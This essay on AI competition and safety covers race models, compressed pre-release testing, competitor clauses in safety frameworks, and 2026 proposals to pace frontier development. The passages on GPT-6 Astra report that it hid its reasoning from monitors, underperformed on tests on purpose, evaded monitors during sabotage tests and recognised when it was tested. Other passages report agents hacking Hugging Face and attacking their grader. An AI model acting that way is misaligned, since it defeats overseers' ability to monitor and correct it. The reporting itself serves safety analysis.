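With a lead of 0.2 and $e = 1$, the chance of disaster falls from 80 per cent to 60 per cent if $k$ is one-half, and to zero if $k$ is 0.8. So the pessimistic result depends on safety being mostly a competitive disadvantage, which is plausible for only some precautions. Customers notice when a model follows instructions badly, but most of them gain nothing from a filter against questions about biological weapons, and some are worse off with it. Competition should therefore encourage the first kind of safety work much more than the second.

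The result also changes if the team responsible for a disaster is liable for a penalty $L$ on top of losing its prize. With $e = 1$, the follower would overtake only if its safety level were above $L/(1+L)$, so the leader could choose a safety level of $d + L/(1+L)$ without being overtaken. If the penalty were as large as the prize ($L = 1$), the leader's safety level would be 0.7 and the chance of disaster would fall from 80 to 30 per cent.

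An equally large loss that fell on every team, whoever caused the disaster, would lower the chance only to 60 per cent, because a team that stays behind would not escape it. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models an extreme case, in which the shared loss cancels out when a racer compares its options and so does not deter racing, however large the catastrophe. This holds only if a racer's restraint makes no difference to the risk. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, restraint reduces the risk, so a greater danger slows the firms down.

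Courts can impose a penalty of this kind only under certain conditions. Askell and colleagues point out that customers can hardly judge how safe a complex model is, and that much of the harm may fall on people who never bought it. A disaster could cost more than the company is worth, and damage beyond that point would not increase what the company stands to lose in court. A severe enough disaster would leave no functioning courts. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, add that companies may accept known risks when profits are at stake, and that racing pressures them to release systems before testing them adequately.

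### The assumptions that decide the result

Competition threatens safety most when being first brings a large, lasting prize. The chatbot market suggests the prize has been modest so far. OpenAI had a long lead in early 2023, but within three years Google and Anthropic had caught up or passed it. On that evidence, $\kappa$ in Gan's model should be small, and companies have less reason to cut safety than they may believe. But companies act on what they expect, and Zuckerberg expects even a two-month lead to matter a great deal.

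Recursive self-improvement could also increase the prize for winning, because a short lead might become permanent. Competition would then be most harmful when the models were most dangerous. Google DeepMind's October 2026 assessment suggests that its own research had not reached that stage.

The effect of competition on safety depends as much on the kind of harm as on the size of the prize. The models give little reason to think that competition lowers safety when customers notice failures and courts can punish them, as with wrong answers or leaked data, and it may well raise it. Customers and courts do much less to prevent rare disasters that would fall on everyone. The remaining incentive is each company's own wish to survive, and in all the models this incentive is weaker in a race than under a common rule.

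Whether rivals can escape the race depends on whether they can observe and respond to each other. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, each team makes only one decision, so the teams cannot respond to each other and escape the race. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can escape if the danger is high enough, each firm can check what the other is doing, and technology is not already too far ahead of safety. Nobody has measured the hazard or the speed of safety research, so nobody knows which of the three ranges today's developers are in.

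## Safety testing when a rival is about to release

Race models predict that a company with a close rival will cut safety to stay ahead. The weeks before a release are a good time to look for this, because every extra day of testing delays income and gives competitors time. Since 2023, employees, journalists and politicians have accused Google and OpenAI of testing too quickly or reporting too late, which both companies deny.

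### Bard and GPT-4o

Google announced Bard on 6 February 2023, one day before Microsoft presented a version of its Bing search engine that ran on OpenAI's technology. Google was already in its "code red", and The New York Times had reported in January that it planned to "recalibrate" how much risk it would accept and to speed up reviews of new AI products.

A group of testers used Bard for six weeks before Google opened it to the public on 21 March. According to the New York Times, two of Google's own reviewers tried to stop the launch that month because they thought Bard made inaccurate and dangerous statements, but Jen Gennai, who ran the review team, took their recommendation out of the report and played down the risks. Gennai replied that she had corrected wrong assumptions and added risks to the report. She told Bloomberg that a group of senior leaders had then approved a limited, experimental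 release with disclaimers. Similar worries had helped to keep Google's earlier chatbot, LaMDA, private.

OpenAI launched GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference. In July the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed its tests for catastrophic risks into one week to meet the launch date, and had invited staff to a launch party before the tests began. Lindsey Held, a spokeswoman, said OpenAI "didn't cut corners" but admitted that the launch had been stressful for employees. A member of the testing team told the newspaper that they had followed the rules, but that this was not the best way to work.

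The Wall Street Journal later reported that testing lasted nine days. Its sources said that a fuller analysis after the launch found that GPT-4o exceeded OpenAI's limit for persuasion, the ability to change people's minds. OpenAI's system card, published nearly three months after the release, rated the model borderline medium on persuasion, a level at which the company's rules allowed release. If the Journal's sources were right, a slower test would have produced a different result, but outsiders cannot confirm their account without the data.

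### Days instead of months

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and spent more than six months testing and adjusting it before releasing it in March 2023. On 11 April 2025 the Financial Times reported, citing eight people, that OpenAI now gave its staff and outside testers only days to test new models. Some testers had less than a week with o3, which OpenAI released on 16 April. One person who had worked on GPT-4 said that testers had found some of its dangerous abilities only after two months of testing.

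OpenAI answered that it had automated many of its tests, and its head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, said the company had a good balance between speed and thoroughness. Automation can shorten testing, since a script can put thousands of questions to a model overnight. It helps less when an expert has to find out what the model can do with better tools or a cleverer approach. METR, the independent evaluator, tested o3 before its release and said it had done so in a relatively short time and with simple tools, so the model might be capable of more than METR had measured.

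Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025, the day OpenAI added a popular image generator to ChatGPT, and made the model free to everyone within days. Fortune reported on 9 April that Google had not published a safety report for it, in apparent breach of promises the company had made to the American government and at international summits. Google replied that the release was experimental, that it had tested the model beforehand, and that documentation would follow.

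A six-page report appeared on 16 April, three weeks after the release. An AI governance expert called it "meager" and "worrisome". In August, 60 British lawmakers accused Google DeepMind of a "breach of trust". The company said it was keeping its public commitments and that outside testers, including the British government's AI Security Institute, had examined its models.

Because Google published late, the public was using the model before people outside the company could check the tests, though the delay does not prove that Google skipped any. Google's use of the word "experimental" is more troubling, because any developer could use the label to compete for users at once and postpone its obligations.

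### Clauses about careless competitors

On 15 April 2025, four days after the Financial Times report, OpenAI published a new version of the Preparedness Framework, its safety policy, which sets two thresholds for models' abilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. A model rated "High" could make existing routes to severe harm much easier, and OpenAI must have safeguards in place before releasing it. A "Critical" model could open up new routes to such harm, and OpenAI must have safeguards in place during its development. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

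The new version also dealt with competitors. If another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own requirements. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, an episode of an 80,000 Hours podcast, summarises this as OpenAI saying that it might have to cut corners if someone else does. The real clause is narrower, because OpenAI must first do four things:

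- confirm that the risks in the world have really changed;
- admit publicly that it is making an adjustment;
- judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
- keep its own safeguards stronger than the competitor's.

Google DeepMind has had a Frontier Safety Framework since May 2024. The framework defines "critical capability levels" at which a model could cause severe harm without extra protection, and the company runs early-warning tests meant to catch a model before it reaches one. Since February 2025 the framework has also required a review of the safety case (the argument that the risk is acceptable) before the general release of a model that has reached one of these levels. In September 2025 DeepMind extended these reviews to large-scale use inside the company.

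Google DeepMind's condition about competitors is looser than OpenAI's. In its 2025 versions, the company describes its protections as recommendations for the whole industry and says its own adoption may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones. The condition does not require a particular release by a rival, and Google DeepMind does not promise to announce when it relaxes its protections. Anthropic, which had a similar exception in a footnote, has since made much of its policy conditional on what others do.

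The reasoning behind these clauses is sound for some kinds of misuse. If anyone can download a model that explains how to attack a power station, a filter on ChatGPT protects almost nobody and gets in the way of engineers who defend power stations. The reasoning doesn't work for loss of control, because if a company responds to a competitor's badly supervised agent by supervising its own less closely, both agents might escape.

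Even for misuse, small relaxations of safeguards can add up. Suppose that a careless developer's model gives a terrorist group a 10 per cent chance of success, and that each further company that relaxes its safeguards adds one percentage point. Five such decisions would raise the chance to 15 per cent, though each company could call its own contribution too small to matter. OpenAI's requirement to keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's does not prevent this, because the least careful developer still sets the level that the others have to beat.

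In December 2025 the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek released the weights of its V3.2 model without publishing anything about safety tests, according to Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek*. The article described the model as probably too weak to be dangerous, but warned that such releases strengthen the case for American companies to cut corners on safety too.

### Scores from outside assessors

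The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, in which Meta has done poorly, is the longest-running comparison. A panel of experts grades each company in six areas, such as risk assessment, safety frameworks and information sharing, and the institute converts the grades to an American grade-point average, where an A is worth 4 and a C is worth 2. These are the scores of the three leading developers:

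| Edition | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 2.13 | 1.32 | 1.55 |
| July 2025 | 2.64 | 2.10 | 1.76 |
| December 2025 | 2.67 | 2.31 | 2.08 |

Anthropic's score hardly changed in the July 2026 edition.

OpenAI's score rose by more than half between the first two editions, while the Financial Times reported in the same months that OpenAI's testers had days instead of months. The score probably rose despite the shorter testing because the panel relies on public documents and a survey that companies fill in. A company can raise its grade by publishing a better framework or answering more questions, even if it tests each model for less time. The institute also cut the number of indicators from 42 to 33 between those editions, so part of the increase may come from the change in method.

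SaferAI, a French non-profit, rates companies only on how well they manage risk, and its results look worse for Google. In July 2025 it gave Anthropic 35 per cent, OpenAI 33, Meta 22, Google DeepMind 20 and xAI 18. Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's scores had fallen since the previous October. SaferAI's founder, Siméon Campos, told TIME that Google made few firm commitments and had released Gemini 2.5 without safety information. Google DeepMind replied that the assessments did not take all of its safety work into account.

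Google's score therefore rose on one scale and fell on the other during roughly the same period. Neither organisation measures how long companies spend on testing, because they seldom publish this, and neither can tell what a company would have done without rivals.

### GPT-6 Astra and readable reasoning

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Rediff's *New AI Models From Tech Giants Raise Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that OpenAI had announced the model the day before, when Anthropic presented Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 and cut its prices for typical work by about a quarter. Cheap models were also putting pressure on OpenAI, and Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI claims GPT-6 Astra is an ethereal 'Alien Mind' with AGI-like qualities* lists DeepSeek's, Google's and Meta's among them.

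The complaint about Astra mainly concerned its design. Modern models work through hard problems by writing notes to themselves, called a chain of thought, which developers read to catch deception or sabotage. The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* first reported that Astra could do more of its thinking without these notes.

A model with recurrent depth sends text through some of the same layers several times. An ordinary model passes each piece of text through its layers only once, so the number of layers limits how much reasoning it can do before it has to write something down. Hashim (2026), in *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, explains that the technique is commercially appealing because it lets a smaller, cheaper model do the work of a larger one.

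Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that Astra's depth was "within a factor of two of GPT-4". A rough calculation shows what that is worth. If a problem needs $D$ steps that must follow one another, and the model can take $d$ steps before writing a token, it has to write at least

$$n = \frac{D}{d}$$

tokens. A problem of 10,000 steps needs at least 100 tokens at 100 steps each, and at least 50 if the model can take 200. Doubling the depth therefore halves the minimum, so Astra still has to write a good deal down on hard problems. But the formula gives only the number of notes, and a model can write plenty of notes that leave out what matters.

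OpenAI's own tests found that kind of problem in Astra. OpenAI reported in the system card that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra was better at controlling what it wrote in its chain of thought, and less likely to include anything incriminating. When testers pushed it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly in a test without being caught, and it sometimes got past the monitors during sabotage tasks. OpenAI added monitoring to all of Astra's outside work with tools, which took a significant amount of compute.

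Rodriguez adds that Astra recognised about half the time that it was being tested, and that it wrote much less when told that somebody was reading its reasoning. By her account, the testers told OpenAI that they could not say whether the model was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. She was arguing for a slowdown, but the system card supports much of her description. David Robinson, who led the writing of the card, resigned in October and said that AI companies "aren't being nearly careful enough", as Zvi Mowshowitz recounts in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*.

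Kahn (2026), in *Why are AI safety experts alarmed*, reports that outside researchers worried most that competitors would copy the technique and take it further, until nobody could read any model's reasoning. Several of them did not think Astra's own reasoning was necessarily much harder to follow. Steven Adler, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, said that if the reports were true, the company seemed to be breaking "one of the few redlines" in the industry. Pachocki answered that OpenAI had limited the technique to keep the reasoning readable. He expected monitoring to get harder, but for reasons that did not depend on the architecture.

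Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan's essay in favour of readable reasoning also used Astra as its example. Shah leads Google DeepMind's work on AGI safety, so he knows the subject well, but he and Dragan both work for a competitor that was about to release Gemini 4 Argon. In their favour, Dragan had taken the same position before Astra existed, when she signed Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, along with staff from OpenAI and Anthropic. That paper's two lead researchers later joined OpenAI and were among those it dismissed in October 2026.

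Pachocki signed that paper too, as Constantin (2026) notes in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*. The signatories asked developers to measure how easily people can monitor their models and to publish the results. OpenAI did so for Astra, and its results were worse than the previous model's. Under the European Union's code of practice, developers must also report on this to the EU's AI Office.

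It is less clear that competition made OpenAI choose the technique. Olson, in *Altman's Opaque AI Is creating a new security dilemma*, blames commercial advantage and the planned sale of shares. But a company with no rivals would also want a model that needs less compute, so the saving is enough to explain the choice. Competition matters more to what happens next, because a rival that keeps its models' reasoning fully readable may now have to charge more for the same performance.

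### Models that companies held back

OpenAI also slowed down for Astra. It paused its largest training run for a few weeks, and it delayed parts of the release by several weeks to build stronger protections against hacking, since Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level in cybersecurity. The extra weeks could not make Astra's reasoning easier to read, because its design was already fixed.

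Anthropic had faced the hacking problem earlier. In April 2026 it announced Claude Mythos Preview but withheld it from the public because it was so good at exploiting software flaws. Selected organisations could use it to find and repair weaknesses in their own systems. On 9 June Anthropic publicly released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, with safeguards that send some requests to a weaker model.

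Anthropic gave up about two months of general sales, and Dario Amodei lists the decision among the company's costly safety choices. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz agrees that these choices were costly but thinks other legitimate considerations forced several of them. Compute might have been one of these considerations, since a company short of chips loses less by restricting an expensive model. Announcing that a model is too dangerous to sell also helps market the next one.

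Anthropic also had room to wait. The research group Epoch AI estimated in June that Mythos's ability to exploit flaws was about seven months ahead of the trend. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, a developer with a large lead has room to be careful, so the Mythos decision fits the theory that competition reduces safety at least as well as it counts against it. The decision would have been a harder test of the theory if another developer had been about to release an equally capable model without restrictions.

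At the end of September, OpenAI withdrew GPT-6.1 Astra over alignment failures just as Google was launching Gemini 4 Argon. Mowshowitz notes in *AI #188* that OpenAI instead released the cheaper GPT-6.1 Sol, at exactly Argon's price. Because it had Sol to sell and the original Astra was still on the market, OpenAI lost less than a company with nothing to sell would have. Even so, this is the best example of a developer stopping a finished model for safety while a rival was releasing one.

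Two late Gemini models are weaker examples of safety testing delaying a release. When Google announced the first Gemini family in December 2023, it held back the largest model, Ultra, until February 2024 to finish safety checks, including attacks by outside testers. The Information had reported that Google was also having trouble with questions in languages other than English, so the model may not have been ready. Google delayed and then dropped Gemini 3.5 Pro in 2026, but no published evidence suggests that a safety test was the reason. Competition may have caused the delay, since a flagship weaker than rival models would have embarrassed Google.

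Sometimes a delay is not the company's choice. The White House apparently held up OpenAI's GPT-5.6 for a time before its release in July 2026, according to Mowshowitz in *AI #176 Part 2*. Someone looking only at the dates could have mistaken this for caution by OpenAI.

### How much release dates can prove

Frontier developers now release models so often that dates close together mean little. If a company's rivals make $\lambda$ major releases a day on average, at random, the chance that at least one falls within a given period of $T$ days is

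$$P = 1 - e^{-\lambda T}$$

With three rival releases a month, $\lambda$ is 0.1 per day. The chance that at least one falls within a week of a company's own release, before or after, is 78 per cent, and the chance that one falls within a day is 26 per cent. In 2024, when the rate was closer to one rival release a month, two releases would have fallen within a day of each other by coincidence only 10 per cent of the time.

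OpenAI probably chose to launch GPT-4o the day before Google's conference with Google in mind, since Google had announced the conference date two months earlier. The launch date alone doesn't explain the short safety tests, because OpenAI could have started them sooner. But employees said that OpenAI shortened the tests to meet the date. The evidence about Bard is of the same quality, because reporters described both the pressure on Google and its reviewers' objections.

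The claim is harder to support for OpenAI's shorter tests in 2025. Competition could explain them, since Google, Anthropic and xAI had all come much closer to OpenAI after GPT-4. But OpenAI had also moved from rare, large releases to frequent, smaller ones, and a model that differs little from the last one needs less testing. Automation also helped shorten the tests. These changes happened together, so comparing GPT-4 with o3 cannot show how much each contributed.

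Announcements about competition can also mislead. OpenAI declared its own "code red" at the start of December 2025, after Google released Gemini 3, and launched GPT-5.2 ten days later. A company cannot train and test a frontier model in ten days, and OpenAI said it had worked on this one for many months. The alarm could only have affected the last stage, such as the choice of release date.

The important decision about Astra, to use recurrent depth, came even earlier. OpenAI must have made it before training the model, months before the launch, when outsiders had no release date to compare it with.

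## Proposals in 2026 to slow the race

Between July and December 2026, the heads of Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI each publicly accepted that AI might improve faster than people learned to control it. All three proposed some form of pacing, which means slowing or staging the development or release of stronger models so that safety work can keep up. None proposed stopping, and each ran a company that would lose customers if it slowed and the others did not.

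### Hassabis's standards body and the employees' letter

Hassabis posted his essay on X in July, shortly before he stepped down as chief executive, and the DeepMind Institute later republished it. He wanted the United States to create a standards body for frontier AI, modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which American stockbrokers fund and which writes and enforces their rules. Technical benchmarks would determine which companies counted as frontier developers. At first these companies would voluntarily submit their models for testing up to 30 days before release. If the danger became serious enough, the body could coordinate a slowdown.

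The law generally requires brokers who deal with the public to join FINRA, and a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises FINRA. Membership of Hassabis's body would be voluntary at first. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns against building superintelligence, was disappointed that Hassabis had no plan for what to do once the testers found a model dangerous. Other critics asked about models that a company never releases. This is a large gap in a scheme meant to allow pacing, because a company can use an unreleased model to build the next one.

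On 28 July more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the American government to support an international effort on the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it. The letter had 1,224 signatures when Mowshowitz reproduced it in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, and it later passed 1,300, according to *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?* by Fist and Khan of the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank.

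The signatories wanted governments to be able to slow AI down later, but did not ask for an immediate slowdown. Fist and Khan think the letter rests on three claims: that companies are close to automating AI research, that doing so would be dangerous, and that having the option to slow down is a good safeguard. Someone who doubts the first claim can still support building the option, since it does little harm if the danger never comes. That may be why the letter attracted so many signatures, and why companies could endorse it without changing their plans.

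### Amodei's call in September

Dario Amodei wrote earlier in 2026 that substantially slowing the technology was "fundamentally untenable", because authoritarian countries would keep going. But in September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he called for a slowdown. One reason was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The other was that OpenAI agents had broken into Hugging Face, and he feared that a similar but more capable swarm could take over the whole internet within 6 to 12 months.

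Amodei also explained why he had not supported the pause campaigners proposed in 2023. Models at that time could not deceive anyone or act coherently in the world, so he thought studying them for signs of misalignment would have been like doing psychology experiments on bacteria. Current models do misbehave in ways researchers can study. He believed that an extra year or two before models reached critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used it well.

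His plan had three steps. First, each frontier developer would give outside evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's, as banks do with some government supervisors. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step alone, and Altman soon promised that OpenAI would do the same. Altman, Hassabis and Elon Musk expressed support for the plan.

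The evaluators' first large report on Anthropic strengthened Amodei's case but also showed the limits of the arrangement. Four researchers from METR spent 11 weeks at the company and concluded that it was improving its models at well-specified tasks roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly with the help of AI. According to Mother Jones's *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), Anthropic removed the most important evidence from the published version because it might help competitors. Outsiders therefore cannot check the finding that best supports a slowdown.

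### The White House Accord

On 29 September, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI, which belongs to Musk's SpaceX, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Trump administration calls all AI "Super Intelligence", so the title does not refer to machines that surpass people. The companies promised four layers of safety controls and audits. Gan points out that the Accord contains no penalties and no limit on how fast the companies develop models.

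The administration added deadlines in December. Reuters reported, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, that the six companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the auditors will start work about a month before they have a common standard to audit against.

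Audits could still make the companies safer, because an auditor may find a weak control that the company's own staff overlooked or tolerated. But a company that passes every audit would still gain just as much from finishing its next model first.

### OpenAI's proposed limits and the meaning of perplexity

On 30 November, a few hours after Amodei published a second essay, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed adjustable limits on how far AI may exceed human ability (UA.News, *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development*, 2026). A company would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before passing each limit. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control.

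Limits like these need a measure that works for every company's models. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had suggested perplexity earlier that month, and had published OpenAI's own figures to start the practice. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which it reads enormous quantities of text. At each point in a passage the model gives a probability to every token that might come next. If $p_i$ is the probability it gave to the token that actually came, over $n$ tokens, then

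$$L = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln p_i, \qquad \text{perplexity} = e^{L}$$

$L$ is called the loss. Suppose a model reads three tokens to which it had given probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. The loss is (0.69 + 1.39 + 2.08)/3, or 1.39, and the perplexity is 4, which means the model was on average as uncertain as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens. If a better model had given the same tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/2 and 1/4, its loss would be 0.92 and its perplexity about 2.5.

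Perplexity has advantages as a yardstick because it does not depend on anyone's choice of exam questions and it reflects better methods as well as bigger computers. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) quotes a METR researcher who thought perplexity much better than counting compute for this reason, though he was unsure it was exactly the right measure.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, answered on 4 December by publishing Anthropic's own loss figures, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He called loss an excellent research tool but saw three problems with using it as a limit. The most important is that companies now train models further through reinforcement learning, the method behind DeepMind's Atari program, and this can make a model far more capable while its pretraining loss stays the same. IT之家's *Anthropic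 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives Kaplan's figures for four OpenAI models. The capability score is Anthropic's version of an index that Epoch AI compiles from many tests:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

If the companies had agreed not to go below a loss of 0.89, they would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scores 12 points higher. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet have almost identical losses but score 130, 133 and 140.

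Kaplan's other objections are about how companies would react to the limit. Any measure becomes less reliable once people have a reason to manipulate it. A limit on pretraining would also push developers towards more reinforcement learning, and a badly designed reward can teach a model to chase its score instead of doing the task. The agents that attacked Hugging Face, for example, had tried to break into the program that graded them. In Anthropic's latest family of models, those with more pretraining did slightly better on automated tests of alignment, though Kaplan warned that models increasingly recognise such tests.

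Kaplan would instead have companies test finished models' abilities, check how well the models can evade monitoring, track how much AI speeds up research, admit outside evaluators and wait before using a new model internally. This combination is harder to game than a single number, but it also gives companies more to argue about. Under Pachocki's proposal, a rival could at least see that a company had crossed a limit.

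### Anthropic's delay and the 14-day wait

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published on 30 November, Amodei outlined a federal law for frontier developers. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* gives a full account of its five elements:

- Companies would assess the risks whenever they start training a new frontier model or using one internally, as well as before release, and would disclose serious incidents.
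- Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test models, and regulators could block training, internal use or release.
- Every frontier developer would have to admit embedded evaluators.
- A company would wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a much stronger model to improve future ones. Safety work would be exempt.
- Regulators would stop companies from training or releasing models above certain levels of ability unless safety had improved to match. Amodei did not say what those levels should be.

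He also announced steps that Anthropic was taking by itself. It had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and would extend the delay if safety progress was poor. It had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work, with more than 100 to follow, and had fixed over 18,000 internal security problems. As an experiment, for 14 days after training a model that advanced the frontier, it would not use that model for research to make future models more capable.

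Amodei called a six-week delay "substantial" because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart (WSOC-TV, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). But the AI Futures Project estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days (Lifland, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, 2026). Lifland thinks this estimate slightly understates the effect.

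The two judgements are compatible, because a delay in one training run does not stop research. Anthropic's researchers carry on with the models they already have, and improve the recipe for the run they have postponed. Suppose the new model would make research $r$ times as fast, and the company gets it $W$ days late. The time lost is then

$$W\left(1 - \frac{1}{r}\right)$$

If the new model would speed up research by 10 per cent, a 42-day delay loses just under 4 days of progress. This simplified calculation gives a figure close to the forecasters'. Other companies also keep training, so the world's strongest model may arrive on the same date as it would have without the delay. In Gan's model, when one laboratory holds back, its rivals slow down too, but by less.

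A waiting period does more because it applies to every new model, including later ones that may greatly speed up research. If a model would double the speed of research, a 14-day wait delays progress by 7 days. Lifland estimates that Anthropic's rule, if it stayed in force throughout the takeoff, would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months.

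Gould and Bostock, in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (2026), used the same forecasting model as Lifland, so their estimates are not an independent check on Lifland's. They found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. The estimated delays are far shorter than the year or two that Amodei said could greatly reduce the risk.

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, supposed that superintelligence was six generations of Claude away. Even if all capability research stopped during each wait, the total delay would be 84 days. But this figure doesn't account for how Anthropic's staff use the time. Better protection against theft of a model is worth having before the model exists, even if the model is delayed by only days.

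### Who gains from the rules

Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture". Regulatory capture occurs when an industry shapes its own rules to suit the companies already in it. An established company can afford licensed testers and risk reports more easily than a newcomer, and Anthropic was ahead when it asked for them.

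Karpf (2026) raised a similar concern from the opposite political direction in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* He agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but he did not want the industry to police itself, least of all led by a company that was winning the race and preparing to sell shares.

Amodei's November plan addresses part of the capture argument. He wants a public agency to set the thresholds, and would exempt smaller companies. He would also let states pass stricter laws and bar companies from using compliance as a defence against lawsuits, two provisions that a company seeking protection from competitors and courts would be unlikely to request. The waiting period would burden the leading developers most, since a company that is behind can often use a rival's released model. The capture argument is stronger against Hassabis's July proposal, in which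 the industry would help to run its own regulator.

Investors did not seem to expect the delay to hurt Anthropic. Its shares closed 15.9 per cent higher on the day of the announcement, although index funds also had to buy them that day.

### Competition law and verification

American competition law forbids rivals to agree to restrict what they sell, and a pact to hold back better models could look like such an agreement. *Coordinated Pausing*, a 2023 paper, had already examined how developers might all pause if one of them found that a model had dangerous abilities. Amodei wrote in September that some of the most useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support. If a law set one waiting period for everyone, the companies would be obeying it rather than making a deal with each other. Pachocki's scheme might also avoid the problem, since each company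 would adopt the limits individually, but any of them could then abandon the limits on its own.

Outsiders also need to be able to tell whether a company is keeping its word. In Fudenberg and Koh's race model, firms find it harder to keep pacing themselves when they can hide their progress from each other. Outsiders cannot easily check Anthropic's delay. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside the company saw the original November date or will see the run start. It also notes that Anthropic had already told investors in October about a delay of more than a month, in a prospectus for which false statements carry legal penalties. The delay is therefore probably real, but outsiders still cannot check its length.

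The 14-day rule is even harder to check because safety research is exempt and Anthropic decides what counts as safety research. An experiment on whether a model follows instructions, for instance, could make the model both safer and more useful.

Embedded evaluators could settle such questions if they saw enough. Anthropic says it is giving six METR staff "employee-like" access, but the company decides how much they see and what they may publish. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz says he thinks the access is less than was promised because the companies have trade secrets to protect. He also suspects that legally required risk reports would not be hard to game.

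### China

Amodei opposes a full pause partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. He says American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, so a long pause in America alone could use up the lead.

ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* disputes the assumption that Chinese developers would keep up their speed if American companies slowed down. It estimates that they are 6 to 7 months behind, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow American work. They train models on the answers of American ones, a technique called distillation, and copy methods that American companies have already shown to work. If this saves them about six months and American companies delayed each release by six months, Chinese developers would also have to wait six months longer to learn from each model, and the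 gap might hardly change.

Restrictions on compute or on automated research would shrink America's lead more than release delays would. But ChinaTalk thinks America would probably keep some of the lead, because each improvement takes several times more compute than the last and China is short of chips. Epoch AI's *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, published in November, estimated that one of China's largest AI data centres has about 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. China has plenty of electricity, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia.

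That ratio comes from one pair of buildings, which is too little evidence to show that it holds for whole countries. If it did, America would have about 14 times China's compute, and would still have 7 times as much after giving up half of its own. If ability also grows with the logarithm of compute, America would keep roughly three-quarters of the advantage that compute gives it.

The gap may narrow. TechNode reported in December that the Chinese developer DeepSeek says Huawei's newest chips already handle substantial live traffic for one of DeepSeek's models. Running a model for customers is easier than training a frontier model, so this is limited evidence about how fast China could catch up.

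Chinese state media were suspicious of Amodei's September essay. The Global Times called it an attempt "to curb China's AI development through technological barriers and regulatory monopolies", as Alberto recounts in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Their suspicion had some basis, because Amodei wanted to work with China on safety while keeping the export controls that deny it advanced chips. The US and Chinese governments have taken one small step together by planning a hotline for reporting AI incidents.

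Whether America needs an agreement with China depends on how much time safety research requires. An American lead of 6 to 14 months would allow the shorter end of Amodei's year or two. Lifland thinks making superintelligence safe will take many years of slower progress. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to convince China that America was serious, and then negotiate. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI have drafted an agreement under which a coalition led by both countries would restrict large training runs and dangerous research. The draft centres on verification because neither side trusts the other.

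### Which steps bind anyone

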